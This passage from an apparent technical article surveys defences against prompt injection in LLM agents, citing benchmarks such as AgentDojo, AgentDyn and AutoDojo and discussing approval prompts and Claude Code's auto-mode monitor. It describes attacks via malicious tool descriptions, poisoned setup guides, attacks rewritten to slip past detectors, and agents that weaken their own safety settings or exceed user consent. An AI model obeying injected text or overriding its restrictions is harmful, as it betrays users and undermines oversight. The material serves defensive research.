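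The June 2025 version of the MCP specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Someone still has to decide which servers to trust, and a server can change after that decision. Bolin notes that MCP servers can change their list of tools during a conversation. He also says that Codex's sandbox covers only its own command tool, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

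Several of the strongest defences assume that tool descriptions are honest. Peters-Gill and colleagues include these descriptions in the trusted information that may shape a CaMeL program. *ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference, criticises two earlier designs, f-Secure and IsolateGPT, for the same assumption. Both aim to protect the agent's planning, but neither does so when an attacker writes the descriptions. Li and colleagues showed on IsolateGPT's public code that a malicious description could manipulate the plan.

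ACE divides the work into three stages. First, a model given only the user's request writes a plan in terms of general abilities, such as "read a file", then "send an email". The model is given no information about the installed tools, so their descriptions can't affect this plan. Next, the system matches each ability to an installed tool and checks the completed plan against rules about which data may go where. Finally, it follows the plan, running the tools separately from one another.

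A tool's description can presumably still influence which of two email tools fills the "send an email" step. It can't add a payment to a plan that has none, and the data rules limit what a badly chosen tool may receive. Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped every attack in InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and completed more than 80% of a set of tool-use tasks. Both benchmarks use fixed attacks, so these results are weak evidence of how well ACE would resist an attacker who has studied it.

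Developers who can't rebuild their agent this way can take simpler precautions. Before enabling a tool, they can check that its description matches what it does. They can then pin the tool by storing a digital fingerprint of the approved definition and disabling the tool if the definition changes. Publishers can also sign definitions cryptographically, which lets the orchestrator confirm who released a definition and that nobody has altered it since. These precautions don't guarantee that a description is accurate, because a publisher can sign a false one and a server can change what a tool does without changing its definition. Under the no-increase rule, approving a pinned definition endorses only that exact text, so any new version needs a new endorsement.

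### Settings within the agent's reach

Many coding agents can write to the folder from which they load their instructions. If that folder also holds safety settings, a misled agent might be able to weaken its own restrictions, and the change would persist into the next session. Correct labels on retrieved text would not help at that point, because the orchestrator would read the altered file as its own configuration.

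Gemini CLI lets a user replace its whole built-in system prompt with a single file, according to Google's *System Prompt Override (GEMINI_SYSTEM_MD)*. The file sits in the project folder by default, and none of the original core instructions apply unless it repeats them. The option is off unless someone enables it, and the interface shows a symbol when it is active. Google recommends the file for rules on safety and approvals, which are the rules an agent should be least able to rewrite.

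Anthropic separates guidance from enforcement in Claude Code. A CLAUDE.md file can influence what Claude does but can't guarantee it. An organisation can block a tool or require the sandbox in managed settings, which the software enforces whatever Claude decides. Those settings protect the organisation only if the agent can't edit them, which is why Jing's design denies the agent write access to its rules. The shop should likewise keep its refund limit in a file that the support agent isn't permitted to change.

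## What happens when the task requires following retrieved content?

Even with every label correct, an orchestrator can't disregard all instructions from strangers, because users often ask agents to carry them out. A developer might ask a coding agent to set up a project by following its README, or an office worker might ask an assistant to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like these the deepest open problem for defences that check actions, and say nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made safe.

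*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that legitimate evidence is useful only if it changes the agent's behaviour. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't show that the retrieved text is hostile, and a rule that the agent must never follow instructions in data is too strong.

### Values, choices and permissions

Suppose the email comes from a supplier. Its text could supply a value, such as the meeting time. It could also determine whether the agent adds a meeting or does nothing, both of which the user has already permitted. Or it could change what is permitted, if it contains a request to share the whole calendar and the agent treats that request as permission.

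Let t be the trusted text, u the untrusted text, and P(t) the set of actions that the trusted text permits.

value or choice: action = model(t, u), where the action is in P(t)

change of permission: the agent acts outside P(t) because of u

The principle forbids only the second. This matches OpenAI's rule on delegated authority, under which an instruction in a tool result has authority only if a higher-ranking instruction allows it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Taken literally, this would stop the support agent from issuing a refund based on anything in a ticket. But one of their designs lets untrusted values select which branch of a program runs, so they also allow untrusted input to influence some of the agent's actions.

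The weaker rule is only as safe as P(t). For example, when Progent's rules allowed payments to anyone, a hostile bill only had to supply one value, the recipient's account.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how the risk grows as users leave more open. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand into three groups:

| Group | What the user leaves to retrieved content | Example |
|---|---|---|
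| Fully specified | Nothing | Change my address to the one given here |
| Parameter-open | Details of the action | Pay the bill in this file |
| Action-open | The action itself | Do everything on my to-do list |

With no defence, AgentDojo's static attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. The detector PIGuard stopped that attack completely. Ma and colleagues then had an LLM rewrite the attacks based only on which earlier versions had worked. These got past PIGuard in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. When the user leaves the action open, an attacker can write the attack as ordinary data, and a detector that looks for instruction-like text misses it.

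Progent, ROPE and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. Ma also led the work on ROPE. DRIFT plans a task in advance and has a model review any departure from the plan. However, on many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT permitted only tools that read data. An agent restricted this way can't act on a hostile entry in the to-do list, but it also can't do what the user asked.

### AgentDyn

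AgentDojo has few tasks that would expose this problem. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan after reading something. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from third parties. A defence can therefore score well by making the agent stick to its first plan and ignore every instruction in retrieved content.

AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life that rule out both shortcuts. Each task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful third-party instruction. For example, a bank may require a one-time code, sent by email, before it approves a large payment. The tasks average 7.1 steps and offer about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues paired them with 28 attack goals to make 560 test cases. They placed the attacks where an outsider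 could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page, and not in text by the page's owner.

The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 71.7% / 0.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 16.7% / 0.2% |
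| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 28.3% / 0.2% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the 12 models tested, so its perfect security score here means very little. Its fixed program can't include a step that the agent learns about only from the bank. Progent had trouble assigning the right permissions across so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did better in these three columns but completed only 1.7% of tasks with GPT-5.1. AgentDyn describes DRIFT's loss of utility as significant, although the two papers share three authors.

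Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask left tasks unfinished. The results therefore describe agents working without user input. An available user could have approved some of the steps that Progent blocked. Approval would probably have helped CaMeL less, because a user can't approve a step that isn't in the program.

The attacks were also weak against newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Progent lowered utility by 55 percentage points but reduced attack success by less than one point. Attacks that Li and colleagues adapted by hand succeeded only 3.0% of the time against the undefended model. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and present AgentDyn mainly as a test of utility.

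Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, completed 55.0% of the tasks, far more than any system that restricts actions. But attacks against it succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. For tasks like these, developers currently have to choose between an agent that attackers can sometimes mislead and one that often can't complete them.

### Delegating authority in advance

The user or developer can decide how much authority to give retrieved text before the agent reads it. The office worker might let the assistant add one event to their own calendar, during working hours, with no other guests. The supplier's email could then determine whether there is a meeting and when, but nothing else. Because the person setting these limits doesn't know what the email contains, they may forbid something the task needs or allow more than they intended.

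People can easily allow too much when they ask an agent to follow a setup guide. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to read a project's files and install the outside packages it needed. They tested nine combinations of orchestrator and model. Some projects' documentation misspelled a package name, while others' listed a version with known vulnerabilities or an untrusted download source. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings, but nearly all of them missed the untrusted sources. Results depended on the orchestrator as well as the model. The same model caught one attack in all 10 runs with one orchestrator, but in only 9 of 30 runs when they changed the orchestrator.

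A package name is a value, but a download source is closer to a permission because it adds someone whose code may run on the developer's computer. A request to install a project's packages doesn't clearly give the README's author the right to add a source. But many honest projects add them, so a ban on extra sources would break a lot of legitimate work. A download address for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, appears in more than 10,000 lists of required packages on GitHub.

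Prompts about security helped only with the kind of problem they mentioned. A check in ordinary code closed most of the gap by verifying names, sources and versions before any package code ran. A developer could set such a check to accept PyTorch's address and refer unfamiliar addresses to the user.

Some defences build broad delegation into their rules. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor that treats content from a source named in the task as benign. If the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor doesn't count instructions in that email as injection. But a user who wants to know what Alice wrote may not want the agent to act on it, and someone else may have taken over her account.

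### Widening the rules during the task

An orchestrator can instead start with narrow permissions and add more as the agent learns what the task requires. A model usually proposes or judges the additions, using the user's request and some of what the agent has read. The untrusted text can then influence P itself, which the principle forbids unless someone with authority approves each addition. Progent can require this approval.

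DRIFT leaves the judgement to a model, and AutoDojo's rewritten attacks exploited this, raising attack success against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are still far below those for an undefended agent. The AgentDyn results show the opposite failure, in which the rules don't widen enough for the agent to finish. The more readily the model adds permissions, the fewer of the bank's legitimate requests it will block and the more of the attacker's it will accept.

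### Asking the user to approve each action

Endorsement works only if the user pays attention and the request is accurate, and there is now a fair amount of evidence on attention.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. One prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

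Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session fits approval fatigue. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

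Fatigue also leads people to delegate too much in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed programs that can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

Even an attentive user can approve a command they should reject. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that mistook a stranger's comment for one from a project's maintainer. The agents repeated this mistake when explaining the commands they proposed, which gave the user a false reason to approve them.

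Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, has a second model approve or block actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. It therefore doesn't directly read a hostile web page's instructions or a misled agent's reasons for following them. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only six of those it allowed, so combining their decisions with the model's would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

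Hiding tool results from the second model makes it harder for that model to judge tasks that depend on retrieved text. If the agent acts on something the user never named, the second model can't determine whether the agent found it in a tool result or made it up. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, the system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

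The default rules also let the agent install packages already listed in a project's files. That is sensible for a trusted project, but Bagmar and Saraf's attacker would edit those same files. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

People may review approval requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a system like auto mode that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, which were about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. The shop could similarly use code to approve small refunds that match its order records and send only the rest to an employee.

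### Harm through text alone

Some attacks need no forbidden action. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to recommend a laptop, and a seller's page leads the agent to praise a poor one. The agent has read only pages it may read and has answered as requested, so it passes a check on tools, arguments and recipients. Such a check would also miss a false summary of a ticket. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL explicitly excludes these harms from its goals, and they expect the problem to grow as people act on more text from agents.

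Defenders of action controls can fairly reply that these controls were never meant to ensure that what an agent says is true. Narisetty and colleagues distinguish content failures, which are harmful statements, from authorisation failures, which are harmful actions, and the defences they study address authorisation failures.

This reply works better for false claims than for hidden instructions. An agent that believes false specifications on the seller's page is still working for the shopper, but one that obeys an instruction there to recommend the laptop has broken privilege separation. Both agents may make the same recommendation, so a check on actions can't tell them apart. Stopping the hidden instruction depends on the model's training or on a strict output contract.

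False text can also undermine the controls on actions. An employee who approves a £400 refund after reading the agent's false summary has given a real endorsement, and the payment code will correctly accept it. The approval screen should therefore show the order record and the customer's own words, labelled as the customer's, so that the employee doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.
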